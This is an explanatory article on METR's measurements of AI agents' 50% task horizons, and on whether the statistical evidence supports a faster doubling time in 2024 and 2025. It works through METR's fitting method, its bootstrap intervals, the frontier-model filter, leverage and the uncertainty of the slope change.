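# Did the growth of AI agents' task horizons speed up in 2024 and 2025? The statistical evidence

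## What is a task horizon, and how is its doubling time calculated?

From 2019 to 2025, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months. Among models released from 2024 on, it doubled every three to four months. That difference may be a real acceleration, or it may result from a small number of models and the method of measurement.

The figures come from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do. In METR's tests, an AI agent is an AI model plus a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools and runs it step by step until it finishes or uses up its budget. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed expressing an agent's ability as a length of time. An agent's 50% horizon ("horizon" for short) is the time a skilled person needs to complete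 tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. For example, if a skilled person needs an hour for a certain kind of task and the agent completes about half of such tasks, its horizon is one hour.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person. People often take a twelve-hour horizon to mean that the agent can work unattended for twelve hours, a reading METR rejects in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its measurements. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people would, largely because they take fewer actions, and the calculation doesn't include their working time.

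In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, METR explained that it measures tasks by length because agents often seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. Length also predicts failure well. In a regression by Kwa and colleagues, the logarithm of human time accounted for about four fifths of the variation in success rates (an R² of about 0.8). Measuring in human time also makes it possible to compare very different models. Ordinary benchmarks go from too hard to too easy so quickly that hardly any can rank GPT-2 and o3 on one scale, but Kwa and colleagues could put GPT-2 at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes.

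The calculation first estimates a horizon from each agent's successes and failures, then estimates a doubling time from a series of horizons.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

METR's first task suite, TH1 (March 2025), had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six were "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. METR wrote these to measure models from before 2023. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from one minute to thirty hours. Examples include looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia (one minute) and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes). The remaining seven were the machine-learning research problems of RE-Bench, each counted as eight hours.

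In January 2026 METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST, dropped 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, uses another suite, TH2.

To measure how long tasks take humans, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only successful attempts count towards a task's human time, and on HCAST and RE-Bench just over half succeeded (286 of 558). METR combines the successful times with a geometric mean, an average taken on a logarithmic scale. Attempts of 30 minutes and two hours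 therefore give one hour, rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give.

The people whose times set METR's scale are new to the work, which makes them slower. On a small set of issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain the code. A one-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer an hour.

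Some of the human times are also estimates rather than measurements. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a typical task has about four human attempts, and that 29% of the 228 tasks have an expert's estimate in place of a usable measurement. Measurements are scarcest for long tasks. METR has measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The calculation treats all of these times, measured or estimated, as exactly known. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) relaxed that assumption and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons themselves changed considerably more. Horizons can change more than doubling times because an error that makes every task look twice as long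 doubles every model's horizon without changing the rate of growth.

With the human times in place, METR runs each agent on each task several times (eight in the 2025 paper, six now) and marks every run as a success or a failure. Some tasks have a continuous score, and there a threshold set at human performance decides. METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 on very short tasks to near 0 on very long ones:

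p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the task's human time, h is the agent's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that best match the runs. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Each task is weighted by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so nine variants of one problem together count as three tasks.

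The fall-off is gentle. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success is four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%, which on this curve corresponds to a β of roughly 0.6. An agent with a one-hour horizon should then succeed about 65% of the time on half-hour tasks, 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. (Whether success really follows human time along so smooth a curve is something Nguyen and Fithian dispute.)

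The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of similar length, not the agent's chance of success on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, a range around its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take humans the same time differ a lot in how hard they are for an AI model.

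### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage uses each model's horizon and release date. The first stage doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the logistic fit doesn't force horizons to grow exponentially, or to grow at all.

METR fits the headline trend only to frontier models, those whose horizon at release exceeded that of every earlier model. Claude Opus 4 came out after o3 but doesn't qualify, because its horizon under TH1.1 is 101 minutes and o3's is 121. METR counts 17 of the 33 models it measured under TH1 as frontier models, and 11 of the 14 it measured under TH1.1. This filter suits the question of what the best available AI can do, since a small, cheap model from 2025 doesn't help answer it. But the filter leaves few points to fit, and a model whose horizon, by chance, measured too high is more likely to be included than one whose horizon measured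 too low.

Each frontier model then becomes a point on a chart, with its release date along the bottom and the base-2 logarithm of its horizon up the side. On that scale one minute sits at 0, two minutes at 1 and 64 minutes at 6, so every step up is one doubling. Steady doubling makes a straight line, and METR fits one:

log₂ h = a + b · (release date in years)

The line's slope, b, is the growth rate in doublings per year. The doubling time in days is 365 divided by b.

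The doubling time can be calculated from two models. In the table METR published with TH1.1, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, dates GPT-5 to August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4. The base-2 logarithm of 3.5 is 1.81 and that of 214 is 7.74, so the horizon doubled 5.93 times in 29 months. This gives a doubling time of 4.9 months, or about 149 days, and a growth rate of just under 2.5 doublings a year. The inputs are slightly out of date because METR corrected a mistake in its fitting in March 2026, after publishing the table, but a GPT-5 horizon one tenth lower would lengthen the doubling time by only about four days.

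No straight line passes exactly through all eleven points, and the gap between a model's point and the line is its residual. A model with twice the horizon that the line gives for its release date has a residual of plus one doubling. METR uses ordinary least squares, which chooses the line that minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. An acceleration would first appear as a run of recent models above the line. Kwa and colleagues found that o3 lay above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a gap at least that large would occur about six times in a thousand if the old trend still held. They took this as a hint that growth in 2024 and early 2025 may have been faster.

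A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for an estimate, given the noise in the data. METR calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means it randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, with repeats allowed, and redoes the whole calculation each time. For the 2025 paper, it did this 10,000 times. The estimated doubling time was 207 days, and the middle 95% of the bootstrap results ranged from 166 to 240 days.

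Estimates for single models are far less certain. The interval for GPT-5 under TH1.1 runs from 117 to 480 minutes, and Lee reports one of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the two-model example, putting GPT-4 at the top of its interval and GPT-5 at the bottom gives a doubling time of 216 days, and the reverse gives 107. That range overstates the uncertainty, because a sample of unusually hard tasks lowers every model's horizon at once, which shifts the line down without tilting it much. Kwa and colleagues say they trust the slope more than any one horizon for this reason. But their bootstrap for the trend keeps the list of models fixed, so it doesn't allow for luck in which models AI companies released, and that luck matters more when there are fewer models.

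In January 2026, METR reported doubling times for three starting dates. The table also shows the growth rate each one implies and the resulting growth over a year.

| Frontier models in the fit | Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth of the horizon in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 on | 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 on | 131 days | 2.8 | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 on | 89 days | 4.1 | 17 times |

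In the first row, METR combined TH1 values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with TH1.1 values for later models, because it did not rerun the three older models on the new suite.

These trends should be compared in doublings per year, which is the quantity the line estimates. Days per doubling is the reciprocal, and it distorts differences. In days, the step from 196 to 131 looks larger than the step from 131 to 89 (65 days against 42), but the second step is a larger increase in doublings per year (1.3 against 0.9). METR's announcement of TH1.1 shows how easily this can cause confusion. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days under the old suite and 131 under the new one, and METR described progress as 20% more rapid. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, but the growth rate is 26% higher. Converting to days also makes symmetrical uncertainty ranges lopsided. A growth rate of 2 doublings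 per year, give or take 1, becomes a doubling time of 183 days with a range of 122 to 365.

A break date is the date at which a fitted trend may change slope. The slope change is the growth rate after that date minus the growth rate before it. For a break at the start of 2024, the earlier rate must come from a fit to the models before 2024 alone. The table's 1.9 doublings a year comes from a fit that starts in 2019 and includes the models of 2024 and 2025, so subtracting it from 4.1 to get 2.2 does not give the slope change.

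## What speed-up has been reported, and on how many models does it rest?

METR raised the possibility of a speed-up in the paper that introduced the method (Kwa and colleagues, March 2025). The first version put the doubling time since 2019 at 212 days (a later version has 207), and its abstract added that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". The two newest models METR had tested, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lay above the long-run line. METR considered the gap hard to tell from noise, though it persisted when METR scored the tasks differently. Four months later, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) described growth as "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

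Forecasts depend heavily on which growth rate is right. In the March 2025 paper, METR estimated when AI agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of late 2029. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% probability that agents would reach that horizon in 2027 or early 2028. METR said it had much less confidence in the faster trend because that trend was based on only six models.

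The figures people now quote for the speed-up come from TH1.1, which METR released in January 2026. The table lists the doubling times METR has reported for each period, up to that release.

| Published | Models in the fit | Tasks | Doubling time | Doublings a year | 95% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | TH1 | 212 days | 1.7 | 171–249 |
| March 2025 | 2023 to early 2025 | HCAST and RE-Bench only | 191 days | 1.9 | not given |
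| March 2025 | 2024 only | HCAST and RE-Bench only | about 3 months | about 4 | not given |
| March 2025 | 2024 only | TH1 | 104 days | 3.5 | not given |
| July 2025 | 2024 | TH1 | about 4 months | about 3 | not given |
| January 2026 | from 2019 on | TH1 | 196 days | 1.9 | 162–223 |
| January 2026 | from 2019 on | TH1 and TH1.1 combined | 196 days | 1.9 | not given |
| January 2026 | from 2023 on | TH1 | 165 days | 2.2 | 129–211 |
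| January 2026 | from 2023 on | TH1.1 | 131 days | 2.8 | 107–161 |
| January 2026 | from 2024 on | TH1 | 109 days | 3.4 | not given |
| January 2026 | from 2024 on | TH1.1 | 89 days | 4.1 | not given |

METR knew early on that the doubling time depended on the starting date. Its exploratory work for the 2025 paper used nine frontier and near-frontier models from 2023 and 2024, and only the longer tasks of HCAST and RE-Bench. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet added, the horizon doubled about every six months, but with only the 2024 models it doubled about every three months. METR concluded that no extrapolation from so little data would be robust, and used the SWAA tasks to extend the series back to GPT-2. The doubling time over the full six years was within 11% of the 191 days for 2023 to 2025, which METR took as support for the slower rate.

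That agreement is compatible with fast growth in 2024, because growth in 2023 was slow. On TH1, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 (March 2023) to 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024), which is less than one doubling in 14 months. It then doubled more than two and a half times in the nine months to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average rate over the two periods is roughly the old rate.

In January 2026 METR still described its measurements over 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. It gave the figures for 2024 onward in a single sentence and in an appendix, without intervals, although it published intervals for both fits from 2023 onward. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, reports METR's current fit in 2026 as 129 days (104 to 158) but does not state the starting date. This is probably the TH1.1 fit from 2023 onward after METR's correction of March 2026,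 because the numbers are so close.

### Why 89 days against 196 is not a test

People usually compare a doubling time of 89 days, from the fit to models from 2024 on, with one of 196 days, from the fit to models from 2019 on. METR's combined series has 14 frontier models, three measured on TH1 and eleven on TH1.1. Nine of the 14 date from 2024 or 2025, and these nine are all of the models in the first fit and most of those in the second.

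If growth did speed up in 2024, the fast years also raise the long-run average, so the comparison understates the change. The two estimates also share errors. If METR overestimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, both lines become steeper. The usual check of whether two intervals overlap assumes separate data, and it isn't possible here because the 89-day estimate was reported without an interval.

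Calculating the change in slope requires a growth rate for the pre-2024 models alone. METR's announcement doesn't give one, but its horizons allow a rough estimate. Kwa and colleagues estimate a horizon of 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in February 2019. On TH1, METR estimates 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, about 255 times as long. That is about eight doublings in 1,726 days, or one every 216 days (1.7 a year).

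METR's rate of 3.4 doublings a year from 2024 on implies a slope change of about 1.7 doublings a year on TH1. Subtracting the long-run rate of 1.9 from 3.4 would give only 1.5.

The slope change is larger on the combined series, at 2.7. The later growth rate is higher (4.1) and the earlier one is lower (1.4). The earlier rate is lower because TH1.1 cuts the task horizon of the November 2023 GPT-4 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-2 keeps its old value. Part of the increase in the slope change therefore comes from remeasuring a 2023 model, which is not evidence about progress in 2024 or 2025.

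These estimates are crude because each pre-2024 rate uses only the first and last model of its period. The direction is still clear enough, since in METR's figures for both suites, growth after the start of 2024 is at least twice as fast as before.

### The models behind the recent trend

METR's announcement gives the number of frontier models on each suite but doesn't list them. Applying the frontier rule to METR's published values recovers the list. For TH1, the list has twelve models since January 2024. Adding GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 gives METR's total of 17.

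| Model | Company | Release | Horizon on TH1, minutes | Horizon on TH1.1, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 5 (3–10) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | Anthropic | June 2024 | 18 | not given |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | between 18 and 29 | not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | Anthropic | October 2024 | 29 | not given |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 39 | not given |
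| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | not in the fit |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | 114 (56–215) | not in the fit |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | not in the fit |
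| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The March 2025 paper includes horizons but no intervals for o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The horizon of o1-preview must fall between those of the two Claude versions, or the rule would exclude either o1-preview or the October version of Claude. The GPT-4o values come from METR's comparison of its old and new software for running the tests.

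METR counts eleven frontier models on TH1.1. Two are the 2023 versions of GPT-4, which leaves nine. The four models marked "not given" must be included to reach nine, although METR's announcement omits their TH1.1 horizons. Lee, describing METR's chart in April 2026, puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes, almost the same as on TH1.

The reported speed-up was based on six models in March 2025 and on nine in January 2026, or twelve on the older suite, TH1. The added models strengthen the evidence and double the period it covers, from nine months to eighteen. But of the nine models on TH1.1, five come from OpenAI and four from Anthropic, and of the twelve on TH1, only Grok 4 comes from another company.

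Several of the nine models are also closely related. o1-preview was an early release of o1, and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were released four months apart under the same name. If OpenAI finds a better training method, it can raise several points at once. The nine models therefore provide less independent evidence about the pace of AI progress than nine unrelated models would.

"Frontier" here also means the best of the models METR has tested. METR warns against treating its measurements as a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Its dated log of additions, which begins in March 2025, lists no Google model until Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026.

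Very small differences in measured horizon or release date can decide whether a model passes the filter. Claude Opus 4.1 qualifies on TH1 because its horizon was 114 minutes and Grok 4's was 109, a difference much smaller than either model's interval. It also came out two days before GPT-5, and would have dropped out if Anthropic had released it a week later. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the list with 122 minutes against GPT-5's 138. When METR ran Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with its new software, it got 164 minutes, which would have been enough to qualify if GPT-5 had stayed at 138.

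Such accidents matter because the excluded models don't count at all. A frontier series can only rise, so a year of disappointing releases appears only as a gap between points. The more models METR tests in a given period, the more measurements that are too high by chance pass the filter.

The list of models also changed between the suites. METR didn't include Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the TH1.1 fit, and all three lie below a line through the TH1 horizons since 2024. Removing them from the TH1 list shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 121. (These are ordinary least-squares fits to the values in the table, without o1-preview.) Part of the faster growth on TH1.1 may therefore come from which models METR re-tested.

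### How much one model can move the slope

Models near the ends of a period have more influence on a fitted slope than models near the middle. The formula for the least-squares slope shows why:

b = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is a model's release date, yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of its horizon, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models in the fit. The formula multiplies each yᵢ by the distance between that model's release date and the average date. A model released on the average date therefore has no effect on the slope, however wrong its horizon is. Statisticians call this dependence on release date "leverage".

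The average release date of the nine TH1.1 models is in early January 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out 47 days after that date and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 320 days after it. If METR had measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet at twice its true horizon, the estimated growth rate would be too high by 0.06 doublings a year, compared with 0.42 for the same error with Claude Opus 4.5.

Errors of that size are possible. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's doubling time of 89 days would become about 98 days if the true value were at the bottom of that interval, and about 79 if it were at the top. GPT-4o is at the start of the trend, so a higher value for it lengthens the doubling time. Raising it from 5 minutes to 10, the top of its interval, gives about 96 days. None of these changes alone brings the doubling time close to 196 days, but each adjusts only one model, and the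 other eight have errors too.

The fit from 2019 on is much steadier because it covers almost seven years. Doubling the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 changes its growth rate by only about 0.04 doublings a year, a tenth as much. Leverage also explains why the doubling time from 2019 on stayed at 196 days when METR changed task suites, while the one from 2023 on fell from 165 to 131. The horizon of the November 2023 GPT-4 fell by 57%. That model lies almost exactly at the average date of the long series, so the change barely affects the slope. In the fit from 2023 on, it is the second-earliest point, so its lower horizon makes the line steeper. METR reports that the long fit became slightly less linear, as one would expect if the trend now bends more.

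In METR's own table, the TH1.1 fit from 2024 on gives 4.1 doublings a year, while the fit from 2023 on, which adds only the two versions of GPT-4, gives 2.8. These two models have so much leverage because they account for more than half of the sum of squared distances in the eleven-model fit. Supporters of the acceleration would reply that both models belong to the slow period and should be left out. That may be right, but the case for acceleration then depends on having chosen the right starting date, and January 2024 comes near the end of a stretch in which the horizon had hardly grown.

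The next table shows least-squares doubling times in days, with doublings a year in brackets, when one end point is dropped at a time. The fits use the horizons listed above. o1-preview is missing from the TH1 fits because it has no exact value.

| Models in the fit | All | Without the first (GPT-4o) | Without the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1, five models to February 2025 | 121 (3.0) | 152 (2.4) | 113 (3.2) |
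| TH1, eleven models to November 2025 | 131 (2.8) | 142 (2.6) | 136 (2.7) |
| TH1.1, the five models with published horizons | 90 (4.0) | 120 (3.0) | 81 (4.5) |

With the models available in March 2025, removing GPT-4o alone eliminates almost half of the apparent speed-up over the long-run rate of 1.7 doublings a year. By November 2025, the TH1 result is much more robust. Removing Claude Opus 4.5 barely changes it, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out five days earlier with a 40% shorter horizon, so the fitted line still ends close to where it did before.

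The TH1.1 fit changes a lot, but the exercise makes it look weaker than it is. The four models without published values were all released between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and including them in the fit would give GPT-4o much less leverage.

The eleven-model fit also gives a doubling time of 131 days from 2024 on, where METR reports 109. Uncertainty about o1-preview's horizon can't explain the difference, since any value between 18 and 29 minutes gives a result between 129 and 134 days. The release dates don't seem to be the cause either, because adding the two GPT-4 versions gives 166 days from 2023 on, almost exactly METR's 165. The reason is unclear because METR's announcement doesn't list the models used for the 109-day figure. If 131 days is the better figure, growth on TH1 since 2024 was 2.8 doublings a year, and the slope rose by about 1.1 doublings a year instead of 1.7.

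## How uncertain is the change in slope?

METR's horizons imply that the growth rate rose by 1.1 to 2.7 doublings a year at the start of 2024, depending on the task suite and the list of models. Whether chance could produce such a change depends on how much error the two slopes contain. Some error comes from the choice of tasks, which could have been easier or harder, and some from the runs, since an agent that fails a task on one run may pass it on the next. Even with perfect measurements, the models wouldn't lie exactly on a line, because companies release them at irregular times and some turn out better than others. METR's published intervals account for variation in the tasks and the runs, but not for the scatter of the models around the line.

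### How METR calculates its intervals

The obvious way to find out how much the choice of tasks matters would be to write several new suites and test every model on each. That would cost far too much, so METR reuses the tasks it has. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, describes the procedure for TH1.1, whose tasks fall into about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks:

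1. Draw families at random, with repeats allowed, so that some families appear several times and others not at all.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the task weights, fit the logistic curve again and record the new horizon.

Statisticians call this a hierarchical bootstrap because each draw takes place inside the one before it. Starting with families matters because tasks in the same family resemble each other. If METR drew individual tasks from the whole suite, it would treat nine variants of one problem as nine unrelated problems, and the intervals would be too narrow.

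The interval shows the range in which the estimate might have fallen if METR had used an entirely new set of tasks of the same kind. In a note that METR published nine months after the 2025 paper, one of the paper's main authors insists that readers take the interval literally. METR's first interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

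Most of that width comes from the tasks. METR puts the effect of task choice at a factor of two in both directions for many models. In the units of the trend line, that is plus or minus one doubling, or a standard error of about half a doubling. (The standard error is the typical size of an estimate's error, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way.)

Luck in the runs matters less. METR tested five models on the TH1 tasks with both its old and its new software, and the horizons changed by anywhere from −35% (GPT-4o) to +34% (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Changes of that size correspond to a standard error of about a quarter of a doubling per measurement. This probably overstates the effect of luck, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better with the old software. Running each task more often would therefore narrow the intervals only a little. Adding tasks helps more. With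 the additional long tasks in TH1.1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The biggest omission from Kwa and colleagues' interval for the doubling time is uncertainty from the choice of models. They resampled the models only in a sensitivity analysis of the date when agents would reach a one-month horizon.

Errors in the human times are missing too. When ErnestScribbler included them, the intervals for single horizons became 14% wider.

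A bootstrap also can't show how a different kind of task would affect the slope, because it only resamples the tasks already in the suite. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 suggests that this limitation matters. The estimated growth rate from 2023 on rose from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year, which is close to the upper end of TH1's 95% interval. That interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, yet most of the tasks were the same. Part of the increase came from changes to the list of models, but METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

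### Errors that cancel and errors that tilt the line

Overlap between two models' intervals is a poor test of whether the models differ. Some critics complain that METR's intervals can't separate GPT-4 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The intervals do overlap, but the models' horizons on TH1 are 5.4 and 18 minutes, a gap of about 1.7 doublings. If each has a standard error of 0.5 doublings and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 doublings, and the gap is about two and a half times as large.

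The errors aren't independent, however, because every model attempts the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between two models' success rates across tasks. Much of that correlation arises because every model does worse on long tasks. But when they compared each success rate with the one expected from the task's length and the model's horizon, a correlation of 0.38 remained, which means that models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks.

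For two horizons that each have a standard error s, and whose errors have a correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

s · √(2 · (1 − r))

With s = 0.5 and r = 0.38, this is 0.56 instead of 0.71, a reduction of about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation between horizon errors may differ from the correlation across tasks. The note from METR makes a similarly modest claim, that the error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller".

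An error that all the models share shifts the trend line without changing its slope, so wide intervals for individual models don't necessarily mean a wide interval for the slope.

This argument is weaker for models that are far apart in ability.

 

Kwa and colleagues point out that measuring a horizon accurately takes many tasks of about that length. GPT-4o's measured horizon therefore depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours. If METR's long tasks happen to be easy for AI models, the estimates for o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are all too high, but GPT-4o's is unaffected. The line then becomes steeper and the recent models appear above the old trend, as they would after a real acceleration.

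A few tasks can affect some models' horizons much more than others'. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, most horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the difference came from the RE-Bench problems, of which TH1.1 has only five.

METR's interval for the trend also suggests that the errors don't simply cancel. From 2023 on, the doubling time under TH1.1 has a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days, or about 2.8 doublings a year, give or take 0.6. If the errors in the eleven horizons were independent, the intervals for the single models would imply a range of about 0.4 either way. This assumes typical errors for the four models without published intervals, but those models lie near the middle and hardly affect the slope. If most of the error cancelled, the range would be narrower still. Errors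 shared by models of similar ability, but not by models far apart in ability, would produce a wider range like METR's.

A tilt matters more when the fit covers a smaller range of horizons. If METR overestimates the difficulty of its longest tasks by a factor of two relative to its shortest, the error adds one spurious doubling. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about 10,000-fold, or 13 doublings, so the error changes the long-run growth rate by about 8%. METR's note uses this argument to defend the seven-month figure. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew by only six doublings, so the same error changes the growth rate by about a sixth, or 0.7 doublings a year. The note acknowledges this problem for 2025 and credits METR's Tom Cunningham with the observation that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

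Nguyen and Fithian found this kind of distortion at shorter lengths. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI models as tasks that take 30 minutes, so horizons could rise quickly through that range, as they did in 2024, without a matching jump in ability. Testing more models doesn't reduce such errors, because each new model attempts the same tasks.

### The standard error of a slope

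The scatter of the models calls for a different calculation. For a least-squares line, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = σ / √( Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

Here tᵢ is a model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date, and σ is the standard deviation of the models' distances from the line, in doublings. The formula assumes that these distances are independent. With evenly spaced releases, doubling the period with the same number of models halves the standard error, while doubling the number of models in the same period reduces it by only about 30%.

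This example assumes that σ is 0.5 doublings, which means that about two thirds of models lie within a factor of 1.4 of the line. Six models released at even intervals over one year have dates of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Their average is 0.5, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.70. The standard error of the slope is σ divided by the square root of that sum, which is 0.5 / 0.84 = 0.60 doublings a year. For eight evenly spaced models over 1.6 years, the squared distances add up to 2.19, and the standard error is 0.34 doublings a year.

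The slope change is a difference between two slopes fitted to separate models, so its standard error combines both:

SE(b₂ − b₁) = √( SE(b₁)² + SE(b₂)² )

The earlier slope adds very little uncertainty to the change in slope. It is estimated from only five models, but they cover almost five years, from GPT-2 to the November 2023 version of GPT-4, so its standard error is only about 0.13 when σ is 0.5. Including it raises the standard error of 0.60 to 0.61 and that of 0.34 to 0.36.

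A doubling time of seven months is 1.7 doublings a year, and a doubling time of four months is 3.0, so the slopes differ by about 1.3 doublings a year. The table compares that difference with the standard error of the slope change, for the evenly spaced examples and for the actual release dates.

| Models after the break | Standard error, σ = 0.5 | Gap in standard errors | Standard error, σ = 1 | Gap in standard errors |
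|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, evenly spaced over 1 year | 0.61 | 2.1 | 1.22 | 1.1 |
| The six models of March 2025 | 0.78 | 1.7 | 1.55 | 0.8 |
| Eight, evenly spaced over 1.6 years | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 1.8 |
| The nine TH1.1 models of January 2026 | 0.37 | 3.5 | 0.74 | 1.7 |

The usual threshold for ruling out chance is about two standard errors. It is higher here because σ is uncertain with so few models. The threshold is about 2.4 standard errors for the March 2025 models and 2.2 for the January 2026 models.

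In March 2025, nobody could have distinguished a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one. The six actual models covered only nine months, so their standard error was larger than in the evenly spaced example. METR's estimate at the time implied a slope change of about 1.8 doublings a year, which is larger than the gap in the table but still only 2.3 standard errors, so METR was right to treat the faster trend as possible noise.

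By January 2026 the same gap is well above the threshold if σ is 0.5, and below it if σ is 1. The published horizons fit the smaller value better. The standard deviation around the fitted line is 0.28 doublings for the eleven TH1 models since 2024 with exact horizons, and 0.47 for the five on TH1.1. If σ were 1, about a third of models would be more than a factor of two away from the line, and none of these is. The true scatter is probably larger than these figures, though, because the frontier filter removes weaker models before the fit.

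### Adding the correlated errors

The independence assumption fails partly because closely related models provide less information than unrelated ones. Treating the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one model, and o1-preview and o1 as another, modestly raises the standard error of the recent slope, from 0.77 to 0.88 for March 2025 and from 0.35 to 0.38 for January 2026.

Tilt is the larger problem because it doesn't show up in σ. The whole line can become steeper while the models stay just as close to it. The error from the tasks therefore has to be estimated with the bootstrap, but METR published no interval for its fits starting in 2024. Its TH1.1 interval for the fit starting in 2023 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.3 doublings a year. Over the shorter period since 2024, the standard error would stay near 0.3 if the error were a pure tilt, and rise to about 0.5 if it grew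 as the formula for independent errors implies.

Combining that with the 0.37 from the table gives a standard error of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 for the slope change. This estimate is likely to be too high because it counts some of the luck in the runs twice. A gap of 1.3 doublings a year is then 2.1 to 2.7 standard errors, which is close to the threshold.

The slope change on the combined TH1 and TH1.1 series is larger, at 2.7 doublings a year, although part of that comes from remeasuring a 2023 model. It is more than four times its standard error, with a 95% range of very roughly 1.5 to 3.9. On TH1 alone, the same method gives a standard error of 0.4 to 0.55, and the slope change of 1.1 to 1.7 is two to four times that. Chance variation in the tasks and models is therefore unlikely to explain the whole change on the combined series, but it could explain the whole change on TH1 if the lower estimate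 is right.

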